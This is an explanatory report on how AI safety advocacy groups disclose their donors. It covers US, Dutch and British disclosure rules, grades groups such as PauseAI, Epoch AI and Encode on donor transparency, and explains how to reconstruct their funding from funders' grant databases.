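# Donor Disclosure by AI Safety Advocacy Groups: What They Publish, What They Withhold and What It Achieves

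## What the law makes public about donors, and why groups are asked for more

AI safety advocacy groups are nonprofits that press governments and companies to guard against harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They publish research and lobby for bills, and some spend money on elections. Few sell anything, so they depend on donations. Donor disclosure means making public who gave, how much and when. The law requires some of this. Anything more is voluntary disclosure, and groups differ widely in how much they provide.

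The pressure to disclose more comes from a charge that a few rich people finance the whole movement. In November 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote that public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups working on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. The circle includes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 pamphlet from a campaign group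 called the Bull Moose Project, goes further and describes well-known safety organizations as fronts that hide their donors' intentions.

After OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics, Ann O'Leary, an attorney for the company, accused them of dodging the question of "who is really funding them". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that she wanted to know whether their backers held equity in OpenAI's competitors. The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta.

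The claim about concentration is well supported. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that their grantmaker Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, although that sum also covers global health and animal welfare. The claim that this money manufactured public opinion is much weaker. Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and two countries can differ on that for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. O'Leary's question is harder for outsiders to answer because it depends on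 what individual donors own, and American law mostly does not make even their names public.

### Tax returns

The information outsiders can look up depends first on a group's legal form. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Advocates often run one of each, with overlapping staff, so that a single campaign can draw on money governed by two sets of rules. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and passes it on as grants. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it acts independently of candidates.

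Most sizable nonprofits file Form 990, an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The return is public and shows the group's income, spending, senior salaries and grants to other organizations. Nonprofits list large donors on an attachment, Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), which apply to tax year 2024 and later, set the general threshold at $5,000 from one contributor in a year. Charities with broad public support list only donors who gave more than $5,000 and more than 2% of the year's contributions. Such a charity with $700,000 in contributions therefore lists only donors who gave more than $14,000, and one with $50 million or more can leave out a $1 million donor.

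A charity must give the IRS the names of the donors listed on Schedule B, but it does not have to disclose them to anyone else. The public copy shows the amount of each gift and describes non-cash gifts, except where those details would clearly identify the donor. A 501(c)(4) does not send donors' names to the IRS. It writes "N/A" in place of each name, keeps the names in its own records and provides them if the IRS asks.

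That exemption is fairly recent. The IRS first dropped the requirement in 2018. Journal of Accountancy reported at the time that the agency said it did not need the names, spent staff time blacking them out and risked releasing some by accident. After a court threw out that change, the Treasury issued the same policy as a formal regulation, which became final in 2020, according to the law-firm blog Inside Political Law (2020). Commenters had objected, but the agency answered that it could get what it needed from the rest of the return.

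The main exceptions are private foundations and political organizations, whose Schedule B is public, including donors' names. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* says that contributor names on an application for tax-exempt status are also open to disclosure, even though the same names on the annual return are not, which a new group may not expect.

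These rules make institutional donors far more visible than individual ones. Foundations must list their grants, and charities and 501(c)(4)s must list grants of more than $5,000 to other American organizations, so a researcher can often reconstruct a group's institutional support from its funders' returns. Individual donors don't have to file a public list of their gifts, so their donations can't be traced this way.

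All of this information becomes public late. A group whose financial year ends in December must file by mid-May of the following year, or by mid-November with an automatic extension. A gift made in January 2026 may therefore first appear, as an amount without a name, about 22 months later.

### Election reports

The law requires much more disclosure for election money. A super PAC must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, with dates and amounts, and the FEC puts the reports online. But when the donor is a nonprofit that keeps its own contributors private, the report names only the nonprofit. Money given this way is called undisclosed money, or "dark money" by its critics, and the AI industry uses it too. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts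 over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

Even donors who are eventually named can go undisclosed until after the election. In the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* calendar, the last report before the November 3 election covered money received up to October 14. Committees had until December 3 to report money received after that. They had to report large advertising purchases within 24 or 48 hours, but those notices identified the buyer without identifying its donors.

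A 501(c)(4) can also buy election advertising in its own name, but the disclosure rule for these ads is contested. For years the FEC required such a group to name only donors who had given toward the particular ad it was reporting, which hardly anyone does. In 2012 the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington filed a complaint against Crossroads GPS, a large spender. The commissioners split three to three in 2015, when four votes were needed to open an investigation, and the watchdog sued. A district court struck down the rule in 2018 and an appeals court agreed two years later, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020).

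The FEC's replacement guidance (2018) applies to any group other than a political committee that spends more than $250 on advertising for or against a federal candidate. The group must name each donor who gave over $200 in the year "earmarked for political purposes", and must mark which of them gave to support such advertising in general. The rule is weak because the meaning of "earmarked" is unclear. Inside Political Law (2022) found no settled answer on whether it covers a gift for getting out the vote, or a check that arrives after the group has presented its political plans to the donor. A donor who gives for general support and doesn't mention elections will usually not be named.

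Enforcement has also been thin, so a group that reads "earmarked" narrowly has had little reason to fear correction. The FEC lost its quorum in 2025. It kept accepting and publishing reports, but most of its other work stopped, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee advanced two nominees to the full chamber (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

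### Lobbying reports and witness forms

Federal lobbying filings disclose a group's lobbying activity and political contributions, but not its donors. An organization with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. It then files a quarterly report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. The report shows what the group spent, which lobbyists it used, which issues they worked on and whether they approached the House, the Senate or an agency. A separate half-yearly form, LD-203, covers political contributions made by the organization and its lobbyists.

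One partial exception is that a registrant must identify any "affiliated organization". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines this as an organization that contributes more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. A funder that pays for a group's entire lobbying budget but leaves the decisions to the staff does not meet the definition. This is the most relevant line on any of these forms for someone testing the claim that a group is a front, because it concerns control as well as money. However, it depends on the group's own judgment of how involved its funder is.

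The spending figures look reasonably sound. From a sample of 101 quarterly reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the stated income or expenses for 94% of all such reports. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. The audit covers only those who file, and GAO has no duty to look for organizations that should have registered but didn't.

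Witnesses before House committees must also follow the "Truth in Testimony" rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), nongovernmental witnesses must submit a curriculum vitae and disclose any federal grants or contracts from the past 36 months related to the hearing, any related payments from foreign governments over the same period, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. They must include grants and payments to an organization they represent. Committees should post these disclosures 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, and no later than one day after it.

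That makes it the first of these documents to become public, but it does not cover private donors. The head of an advocacy group that drew its whole budget from one American billionaire could truthfully enter "none" under both grants and foreign payments. Committees have not always kept to the timetable. Reporters at the Investigative Reporting Workshop, who built a database of forms from 2011 to 2018, found that some were mislabeled, some were listed under the wrong witness and some changed well after the hearing.

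### One gift by four routes

Suppose an investor named Hale gives $1 million on October 15, 2026, to support stricter rules for AI developers. Unless noted, each organization that receives the money keeps its books by the calendar year.

If Hale gives directly to a charity, the charity names her on Schedule B, which it sends to the IRS. The public copy, due between mid-May and mid-November 2027, lists her only as a numbered contributor of $1,000,000, so nobody outside the charity and the IRS learns who gave the money. If she gave through her own private foundation instead, the foundation's return would name both her and the charity.

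Hale might instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity, often one set up by an investment firm. She takes her tax deduction on October 15, when the money enters the account, and later recommends a grant. Federal law sets no deadline for the sponsor to pay it, but suppose it does so in November. The sponsor is now the legal donor, so the advocacy charity enters the sponsor's name on its Schedule B. The public can find the payment in the list of grants in the sponsor's tax return, but nothing there connects it to Hale. If the sponsor's fiscal year ends on June 30, as many do, that return would be due in November 2027, or May 2028 with an extension. Hale can also ask the sponsor to withhold her name from the advocacy charity, which then could not publish it even if it wanted to.

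Hale cannot deduct a gift to a 501(c)(4), but she has more privacy. The group's return will list her $1,000,000 contribution with "N/A" in place of her name, so the IRS will not learn her name either unless it asks. If Hale earmarked the gift for political purposes and the group then buys advertisements against a candidate, it must name her in its FEC report for the last quarter of the year, due at the end of January 2027. If she gave for general support, the group does not have to name her.

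If the 501(c)(4) then gives $1 million to a super PAC on October 20, the super PAC reports the contribution by December 3, a month after the election, and names the 501(c)(4) as the giver, not Hale. Federal law forbids contributions in another person's name, so Hale may not use the group as a conduit, but its leaders may legally decide later to spend her general gift on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes how Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI safeguards, sends money to three PACs in this way. If Hale had given to the super PAC herself, the same December report would have listed her name, occupation and employer.

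| Route of the $1 million | Name the public sees | Where | Due date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly to a charity | None, only the amount | Charity's Form 990 | May to November 2027 |
| Through a donor-advised fund | The fund's sponsor | Sponsor's Form 990 | November 2027 to May 2028 |
| To a 501(c)(4), for general support | None, only the amount | Group's Form 990 | May to November 2027 |
| From a 501(c)(4) to a super PAC | The 501(c)(4) | Super PAC's FEC report | December 3, 2026 |

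None of these filings would answer O'Leary's question about equity. Even the super PAC report, the most detailed of them, gives the donor's employer but not the donor's investments, so it would not show whether Hale held shares in a competitor of OpenAI.

### Dutch and British rules

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has its global body in the Netherlands and a national group in Britain. The Dutch foundation has ANBI status, which makes gifts to it tax-deductible and requires it to publish information about itself. PauseAI's *Legal Information* page shows the kind of information required: the foundation's purpose, a policy plan, the names of the board, the rule on their pay and an account of how it raises and uses money. Its first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, with an annual report due within six months. ANBI status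 does not require a foundation to name its donors.

British law is similar on this point. Charities and companies file annual accounts with a public regulator or registry, but the accounts generally do not list individual donors. Election campaigning is again the exception. A group that spends more than a set amount on it must register with the Electoral Commission and report the larger donations it received for that purpose.

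### Why American law protects donors' names

The protection goes back to the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state, and an Alabama court ordered it to hand over its members' names and addresses. The NAACP refused and was fined $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in its favor. The NAACP had shown that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became public. The Court reasoned that people who expect such reprisals will not join, so forcing a group to disclose its members can suppress it as effectively as a ban. It also found that the state had not given a sufficient reason for demanding the list.

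*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended the principle to large donors. California required charities that raised money in the state to file their complete Schedule B with its attorney general, and promised to keep it confidential. Two conservative nonprofits challenged the requirement. State staff had already put nearly 2,000 of these schedules on a public website by mistake. The Court struck the requirement down by six votes to three for all charities, including those whose donors had no reason to fear reprisals. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose, and that California had hardly ever used the schedules to start an investigation. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought charities should first have to show that disclosure was likely to expose their donors to reprisals.

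The Court has treated elections differently. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it upheld disclosure requirements because voters have an interest in knowing who pays to influence their choice. Hale's name would therefore be public if she gave to the super PAC but not if she gave to the charity, although she might want both to work for the same law.

The NAACP's argument fits some AI safety donors better than others. An engineer at an AI company who gives to a group that criticizes the employer has a plausible fear of reprisal. A billionaire whose foundation already publishes its grants risks much less by being named again. Both court rulings limit only what a government may demand. A group can still publish every name and amount if its donors consent, which is why critics direct their question to the groups themselves.

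## Publishing a donor list

A group that wants to answer its critics can list its donors on its website. Epoch AI's *Funders* page is among the most detailed lists in the field. Epoch is a nonprofit that publishes data and research on AI progress. It does not lobby, but it relies on some of the same donors as groups that do. The page lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, with the donor and month for each and the amount for nearly all. The largest is $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

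Most advocacy groups publish far less than this. Some name their donors but not the amounts they gave, and others only describe the kinds of donors they have. Each detail a group includes or omits changes what an outsider can work out.

### What each detail reveals

Publishing donors' names, rather than a label such as "individual donors", lets readers look into those donors' other interests. Epoch lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Readers can therefore see that an early investor in one AI developer has paid for research on the whole industry, which is the kind of link O'Leary was asking about.

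Exact amounts let readers measure how much a group depends on one source. Coefficient Giving's entries on Epoch's page add up to about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million total, or 96%. Many organizations publish bands instead, which can hide this dependence. If a group with an income of $2 million lists its main donor under "$500,000 and above", that donor might have given anywhere from a quarter of the income to nearly all of it.

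Even Epoch's figures have gaps. Epoch gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences or for its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. An outsider can calculate Coefficient Giving's share of the listed donations, but not the share of Epoch's total income from AI companies. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which a donor list would not show.

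The threshold for inclusion should depend on the size of the group's budget. A $70,000 threshold is about a quarter of one percent of the donations Epoch has listed for 2026, but more than 8% of everything PauseAI has raised since 2023, so it would hide some of PauseAI's most important donors. It also matters whether the threshold applies to each gift or to each donor's total. Epoch applies it to each gift, so someone who gave $60,000 twice would not be listed.

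If a donor list includes dates, a reader can calculate a donor's share for any year. Coefficient Giving supplied 86% of Epoch's listed donations in 2025 and 98% in 2026. The reader can also see whether a gift came before or after a group took a position the donor would like.

A grant's purpose indicates how much say the donor had over the work. Epoch separates general support, which it can spend as it likes, from grants for specific projects, such as the $2.74 million that Coefficient Giving provided for a public tracker of data centers. Open Contracting, which works on government procurement rather than AI, gives more detail in *Our finances*. It marks almost every grant as restricted or unrestricted, lists start and end dates, and lets readers download the whole table as a spreadsheet with links to its reports to donors.

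Groups that publish their donors have to decide whom to name when a gift comes from a donor-advised fund (DAF), because the legal donor is the fund's sponsor. Epoch names the person and adds the words "DAF donation". It lists Tallinn and two others this way, whose gifts total $1.1 million, so its page identifies people whom a tax return would not. In its *Funding principles*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, credits one grant to the sponsor DAFgiving360 and also names the account behind it, the LAD Climate Fund. For another grant it names only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both makes grants of its own and sponsors thousands of donor-advised accounts, so readers cannot tell which kind of money CFG received.

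Lists also go out of date. Epoch had its October 2026 grants online by early December, months before its tax return for that year is due. All eight donations in an earlier version of its list, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, are still on the current page. If a group deletes entries after a year or two, readers can no longer see whether its main donor has changed. Since that version, Epoch has also lowered its threshold from $100,000 to $70,000, which let it add amounts for Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological risks that it had previously listed as a collaborator with no figure.

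### PauseAI's largest donor

Among campaign groups, PauseAI comes closest to Epoch's level of detail. Its donation page links to a funding page that lists donors and the amounts they gave. The listed gifts total about €715,000 since 2023. The largest was €422,961 from the Future of Life Institute in 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and makes grants to other groups.

The institute's share of the total is therefore 422,961 ÷ 715,000, or about 59%. Its share of PauseAI's income in 2025 alone must be at least as high, because the whole grant arrived that year while some of the other money came earlier or later. All the other donors together gave about €292,000 over the whole period. If *x* is the part of that sum that arrived in 2025, the institute's share for the year is:

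422,961 ÷ (422,961 + *x*)

If a third of the other money came in 2025, *x* is about €97,000 and the share is 81%. If half of it did, the share is 74%. It falls to 59% only if every other donor since 2023 gave in 2025.

A critic could fairly quote the 2025 figure, and PauseAI the figure for the whole period. PauseAI's first annual report covers nearly two years, so the share calculated from it will be different again. Anyone who cites a donor's share should state the period.

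Groups should also say which organization their donor list covers. PauseAI's list is for the global body in the Netherlands. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes a $200,000 grant to the American group, which is a separate organization, so the grant does not belong in the Dutch total. PauseAI UK is also separate and has donors it does not name.

If the institute withdrew its funding, PauseAI would lose most of its income, but the institute's budget would hardly change. The institute granted $26.7 million to charitable organizations in 2025, and its gift to PauseAI was equal to less than 2% of that. This imbalance is a reason to ask how much influence the institute has over PauseAI, but the amounts alone cannot show whether it has used any.

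### Names without amounts

Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI laws, names seven funders on its *Donate* page, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The page gives no amounts or dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the seven gave similar sums or one supplied most of the budget.

Encode, which refuses money from some kinds of donor, also reports gifts from "rank-and-file employees" at all of the leading AI companies. It does not name them, which is understandable given the risk of reprisals, but it also doesn't say how much they gave. The amounts matter because a few engineers giving $100 each would be a sign of goodwill, but a competitor would have reason to ask questions if employees with valuable shares in one company supplied a third of the budget.

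A group can answer that question without naming anyone. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees, 32% from those of Anthropic employees, and none directly from AI developers. Readers can learn more about ties to competing companies from those two percentages than from Encode's seven names, and no individual donor is exposed.

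Like Encode's page, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names donors without indicating how much each gave. ARI, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI policy, lists three organizations, including Coefficient Giving, and three individuals or couples. Two of the couples are ARI's founders, Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend, and their wives. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, but ARI's page lists the same funder, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, in the same sentence as individuals who may have given far less.

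CFG's donor list is more structured. It names the two foundations that provided CFG's seed money, says this money covers baseline costs for the first five years, and lists supporters of particular programs separately. CFG also discloses that one of the two foundations, the Dreamery Foundation, has backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties, which few groups would volunteer about a donor. The page gives no amounts, and CFG refers readers to an annual financial overview for more.

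### The Future of Life Institute's own income

The Future of Life Institute shows how a group can publish a lot about its finances and still leave its income obscure. The institute's *Finances* divides its 2025 spending of $46.2 million into six categories, with exact figures for each. It mentions more than 1,800 donations since the institute's founding, from "a wide range of donors". It names Vitalik Buterin as the largest donor "by far" but does not give the size of his 2021 gift. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative site InfluenceWatch, puts the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. On its 2025 income, the institute writes only that it did "limited fundraising" and covered the rest of its spending from funds that function as an endowment.

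Its audited accounts are much more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, available in the German parliament's lobby register, report that one donor accounted for 99% of revenue in 2025. They also record $45,197,838 in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization whose board includes the institute's executive director. Total contributions were $45,234,659, so all other donors together gave about $37,000.

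The finances page does not mention Lightcone. Lightcone probably holds the endowment, since the institute's own assets at the end of 2025 were only $5.7 million, about six weeks' spending. If so, most of the money may have originally come from Buterin's gift, but neither the page nor the accounts confirm this.

The Future of Life Institute used to publish more about its income. InfluenceWatch quotes it as reporting $624,714 for 2023, including $600,000 from one individual. The previous version of the institute's *Finances* page listed $85,000 from "individual and new donors" for 2024, with the endowment covering the rest of its spending. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which draws on tax returns, shows revenue of $21.3 million for 2024. Both figures can be right if the return counted transfers from the endowment as revenue. But people who read only the institute's page would not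 have known that its tax return showed about 250 times as much revenue.

PauseAI has named its largest donor and stated the amount, which is all that critics usually ask of a group. But almost all of that donor's own money came from a foundation few readers will have heard of, and PauseAI's donor list can't show this.

### Groups that name no donors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes its donors only by type. *Governance* states that all of IAPS's money comes from nonprofit philanthropic organizations and individuals. This rules out direct corporate funding but doesn't show how many donors IAPS has. Tax records are less help than usual because IAPS's fiscal sponsor, the think tank Rethink Priorities, receives and holds its money and includes IAPS's finances in its own return.

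The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and advocacy, lists several ways to give in *Help us mitigate AI risks* but names no donors there. The home page of its 501(c)(4) counterpart, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, names none either. ControlAI campaigns in Britain and the United States against the development of superintelligence, and its *About Us* page also names no donors. The page does say that ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in America, so readers at least know which public records to look for.

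A group's donors can be public even if its own site doesn't name them, because some funders publish their grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) records $1,866,559 for CAIS, meant to cover about a year of operations as Open Philanthropy ended its support. CAIS therefore gains little privacy by leaving the grant off its site, and it misses the chance to point out that Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding it.

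FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead publishes its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and its original application for tax-exempt status in *We are committed to transparency*. Readers don't have to search for these documents, but only the application might include contributors' names.

### Which pages came before the attacks

Some of the fuller lists predate David Sacks's post of November 2025. A copy of PauseAI's site from November 2024 already links to a funding page. The earlier version of Epoch AI's list stops at January 2025, and CFG's supporters' page was online by October 2025. None of these groups could have started its page in response to that post, although Weiss-Blatt and others were already writing about the movement's donors.

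ARI edited its page in November 2025 or later, since the page refers to Coefficient Giving, a name that Open Philanthropy adopted that month. The edit could have been a routine correction. The pages of Encode and IAPS are undated.

The Future of Life Institute's changes look more like a reply to critics. The old version ruled out money from "Big Tech" and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The current one adds that this includes Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The institute used to write that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who is a past donor and a board member. Now it explains that he is one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy. It has also replaced rough spending percentages with dollar amounts that auditors approved in June 2026, and no longer gives an income figure.

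### Grading the pages

Transparify, a project that rates think tanks and advocacy groups on how openly they disclose their funding, has used the same scale since 2013. Transparify defines the levels as follows:

- **Five stars:** all donors listed, with the amounts and the projects they paid for.
- **Four stars:** all donors above $5,000 listed in at least four precise bands, with no more than 15% of funding from anonymous donors.
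- **Three stars:** all or most donors listed in two or three broad bands.
- **Two stars:** all or many donors listed, with little or no financial information.
- **One star:** some donors listed, but not systematically.
- **No stars:** no relevant information.

Transparify's *What do we rate?* also allows groups to combine small gifts into a single line. Groups lose a star if the information is more than two years old, and all their stars if it is more than three. Tax filings count only if the group links to them from its own site. Two raters score each group separately, and a third person settles any disagreement.

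The grades below come from applying those criteria to each group's funding page or the nearest equivalent. They are not Transparify's own ratings.

| Group | Donors named | Amounts | Stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Yes | Exact | 4 or 5 |
| Epoch AI | For gifts of $70,000 or more | Exact, with one missing | 4 |
| CFG | Yes | None on the page | 2 |
| Encode | Seven funders | None | 1 |
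| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Three organizations, some individuals | None | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | A few, including the largest | None | 1 |
| IAPS | None, only types | None | 0 |
| CAIS | None | None | 0 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | None | None | 0 |
| ControlAI | None | None | 0 |

Several of these grades are judgment calls. PauseAI's grade assumes that unnamed donors supply no more than 15% of its money, and the fifth star depends on whether it explains what each gift was for. Epoch's page has most of what five stars require, but its threshold is 14 times the $5,000 in Transparify's wording, so a strict rater might give it fewer than four. Encode and ARI introduce their donors with the word "include" or "including", so their lists may be incomplete, though a generous rater might give each of them two stars. CFG could gain a star or more from its annual overview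 if that contains amounts. The Future of Life Institute might also score higher for the filings it links to. Its detailed spending table earns nothing, because Transparify rates only information about income.

The scale has limits that matter for this field in particular. It measures how openly a group discloses its funding, so Epoch can score well even though 96% of its listed money comes from one source. Transparify does not examine whether the donors are themselves transparent, so PauseAI gets full credit for naming the Future of Life Institute, wherever the institute's money comes from. The ratings also depend on groups telling the truth, and Transparify has rated one organization "deceptive" after a secret funding arrangement became public.

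Donor disclosure varies widely among think tanks too. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* scored the 50 leading American think tanks on five yes-or-no questions. It found nine fully transparent and 23 partly so, while 18 did not reveal their donors at all. The comparison is rough, since its scale differs from the one used here and this report covers only a small selection of AI groups. It does suggest that publishing no donor list is common, and that a group which publishes exact amounts discloses more than most leading think tanks.

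Improving a donor page usually takes little time. Transparify estimates that a group needs a few hours, and for Encode or ARI much of the work would be adding amounts and dates to names they already publish. Getting permission may take longer, especially from individuals who gave on the understanding that they would stay anonymous. A group can avoid that problem with future donors by telling them, before they give, what it will publish.

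## Checking a list against funders' grant databases

Encode names its donors but not how much each gave, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) names none on its donation page. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps because several large funders publish grant databases, which list who received each grant, how much it was and when it was made.

Researchers can rebuild a group's income by searching each likely funder's database for every legal name the group has used and any fiscal sponsor that has held its money, noting how many years each grant covers and whose money it was. After removing duplicates, they can add up the grants for one financial year and compare the total with the contributions on the group's tax return. If a charity reported $2 million in contributions and the databases account for $1.4 million, the other $600,000 came from donors outside the databases, and could be thousands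 of small gifts or a single large one. The gift sizes on the public copy of Schedule B usually show which.

### What each funder publishes

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has its own database with "the vast majority" of the grants it has ever made. AI grants appear in more than one of these databases, so searching only one can miss some. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders, counted 226 public AI safety grants across two funds in 2025, worth about $400 million.

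The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, has independent assessors evaluate them and recommends which grants a few wealthy donors, above all Jaan Tallinn, should make. Its public list is the most useful one for checking advocacy groups, because each row names the donor as well as the group funded, the amount, the purpose and the charity that actually receives the money. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in the main round of 2026, which should distribute $63.64 million. Where both men gave to the same group, the row shows a separate amount for each.

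EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. For each grant, its database lists the fund, the grantee, the payout and a summary of the project. EA Funds launched the database to increase accountability and to show applicants the kinds of projects it supports. Manifund, a funding platform that made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, publishes everything, including applicants' proposals and their answers to donors' questions.

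The Future of Life Institute describes individual grants on its website, such as $200,000 to PauseAI US. Omidyar Network, founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar, also lists its grants. It gives through both a private foundation and a limited liability company. Only the foundation has to file a public tax return, so Omidyar Network's list may be the only record of the company's grants.

In *EA Grants Database*, Brian Foerster (2026) announced a site that combines several of these sources. It is a convenient place to start, but relying on it alone is risky. Soon after the site launched in February 2026, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although one of the funder's own pages listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the problem the same day.

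### Encode and The Midas Project

A search of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for "Encode" returns two rows. One, from the 2025 round, shows $516,000 from Tallinn to Encode AI Corporation for general support. The other, from 2024, shows $50,000 for Encode Justice, the group's earlier name, with the March On Foundation as the receiving charity.

The next step is to open the round's announcement, which gives details the list omits. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the $516,000. It also shows a "speculation grant" of $234,000, which the fund awards before the round ends. The fund deducts such advances from the final sum, so the $516,000 includes the $234,000.

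Encode also appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), with figures of $50,000 and $170,000. These are suggestions to other donors, showing what the process would have given Encode with another $5 million or $15 million to spend.

| Figure for Encode | Amount | Include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 recommendation | $516,000 | Yes |
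| 2025 speculation grant | $234,000 | No, the $516,000 includes it |
| Suggestion with $5 million more | $50,000 | No, Tallinn did not offer it |
| Suggestion with $15 million more | $170,000 | No, Tallinn did not offer it |
| 2024 recommendation | $50,000 | Yes, under 2024 |

The correct total for the two rounds is $566,000, although adding up every figure gives $1,020,000. The $566,000 is the amount the fund recommended, and only a tax return or Encode itself could confirm that the money arrived. Working out how much Encode depends on Tallinn would also require Encode's total income.

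The same check works for The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that runs pressure campaigns against AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows $31,000 for the group in 2024, and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the same figure, including a $10,000 advance. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, also confirmed the amount on Manifund, where he wrote that it was the group's biggest institutional grant so far. He had heard that some institutions found its work too adversarial to support. Most of its other money had come from individuals, so funders' databases will reveal little about a group like this.

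Funders' grant databases reveal a lot about some groups that name no donors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund appears in the fund's list four times between 2023 and 2025, for a total of $3.8 million from Tallinn. IAPS appears in each of the last three main rounds. Its 2026 entry is for $10,000 from Tallinn and $465,000 from Moskovitz.

The fund's list can also be more current than the donor page of a group that discloses well. In the 2026 round, the fund recommended that PauseAI's global body receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn's amount alone exceeds the €715,000 in gifts that PauseAI's page lists from all donors since 2023. Once the money arrives, Tallinn will replace the Future of Life Institute, on whose board he sits, as PauseAI's largest donor.

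### Where the totals go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a recommendation as a payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants, for logistical reasons. Others are matching pledges, which a group can claim only by raising money elsewhere. These made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025. The $572,000 recommended for IAPS that year included a $300,000 pledge that required it to raise the same amount from others by the end of June 2026.

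The fund's list can also understate what a group received. In the 2025 round, CAIS got an advance of $433,911, but its final recommendation was only $289,000. Under the fund's rules, a group in this position keeps the advance and gets nothing more, yet the list shows $289,000. The 2024 entries show the advance in such cases. The Effective Institutions Project, for example, is listed at its $210,000 advance, although its recommendation was $145,000. The round announcements are the safer source because they give both figures.

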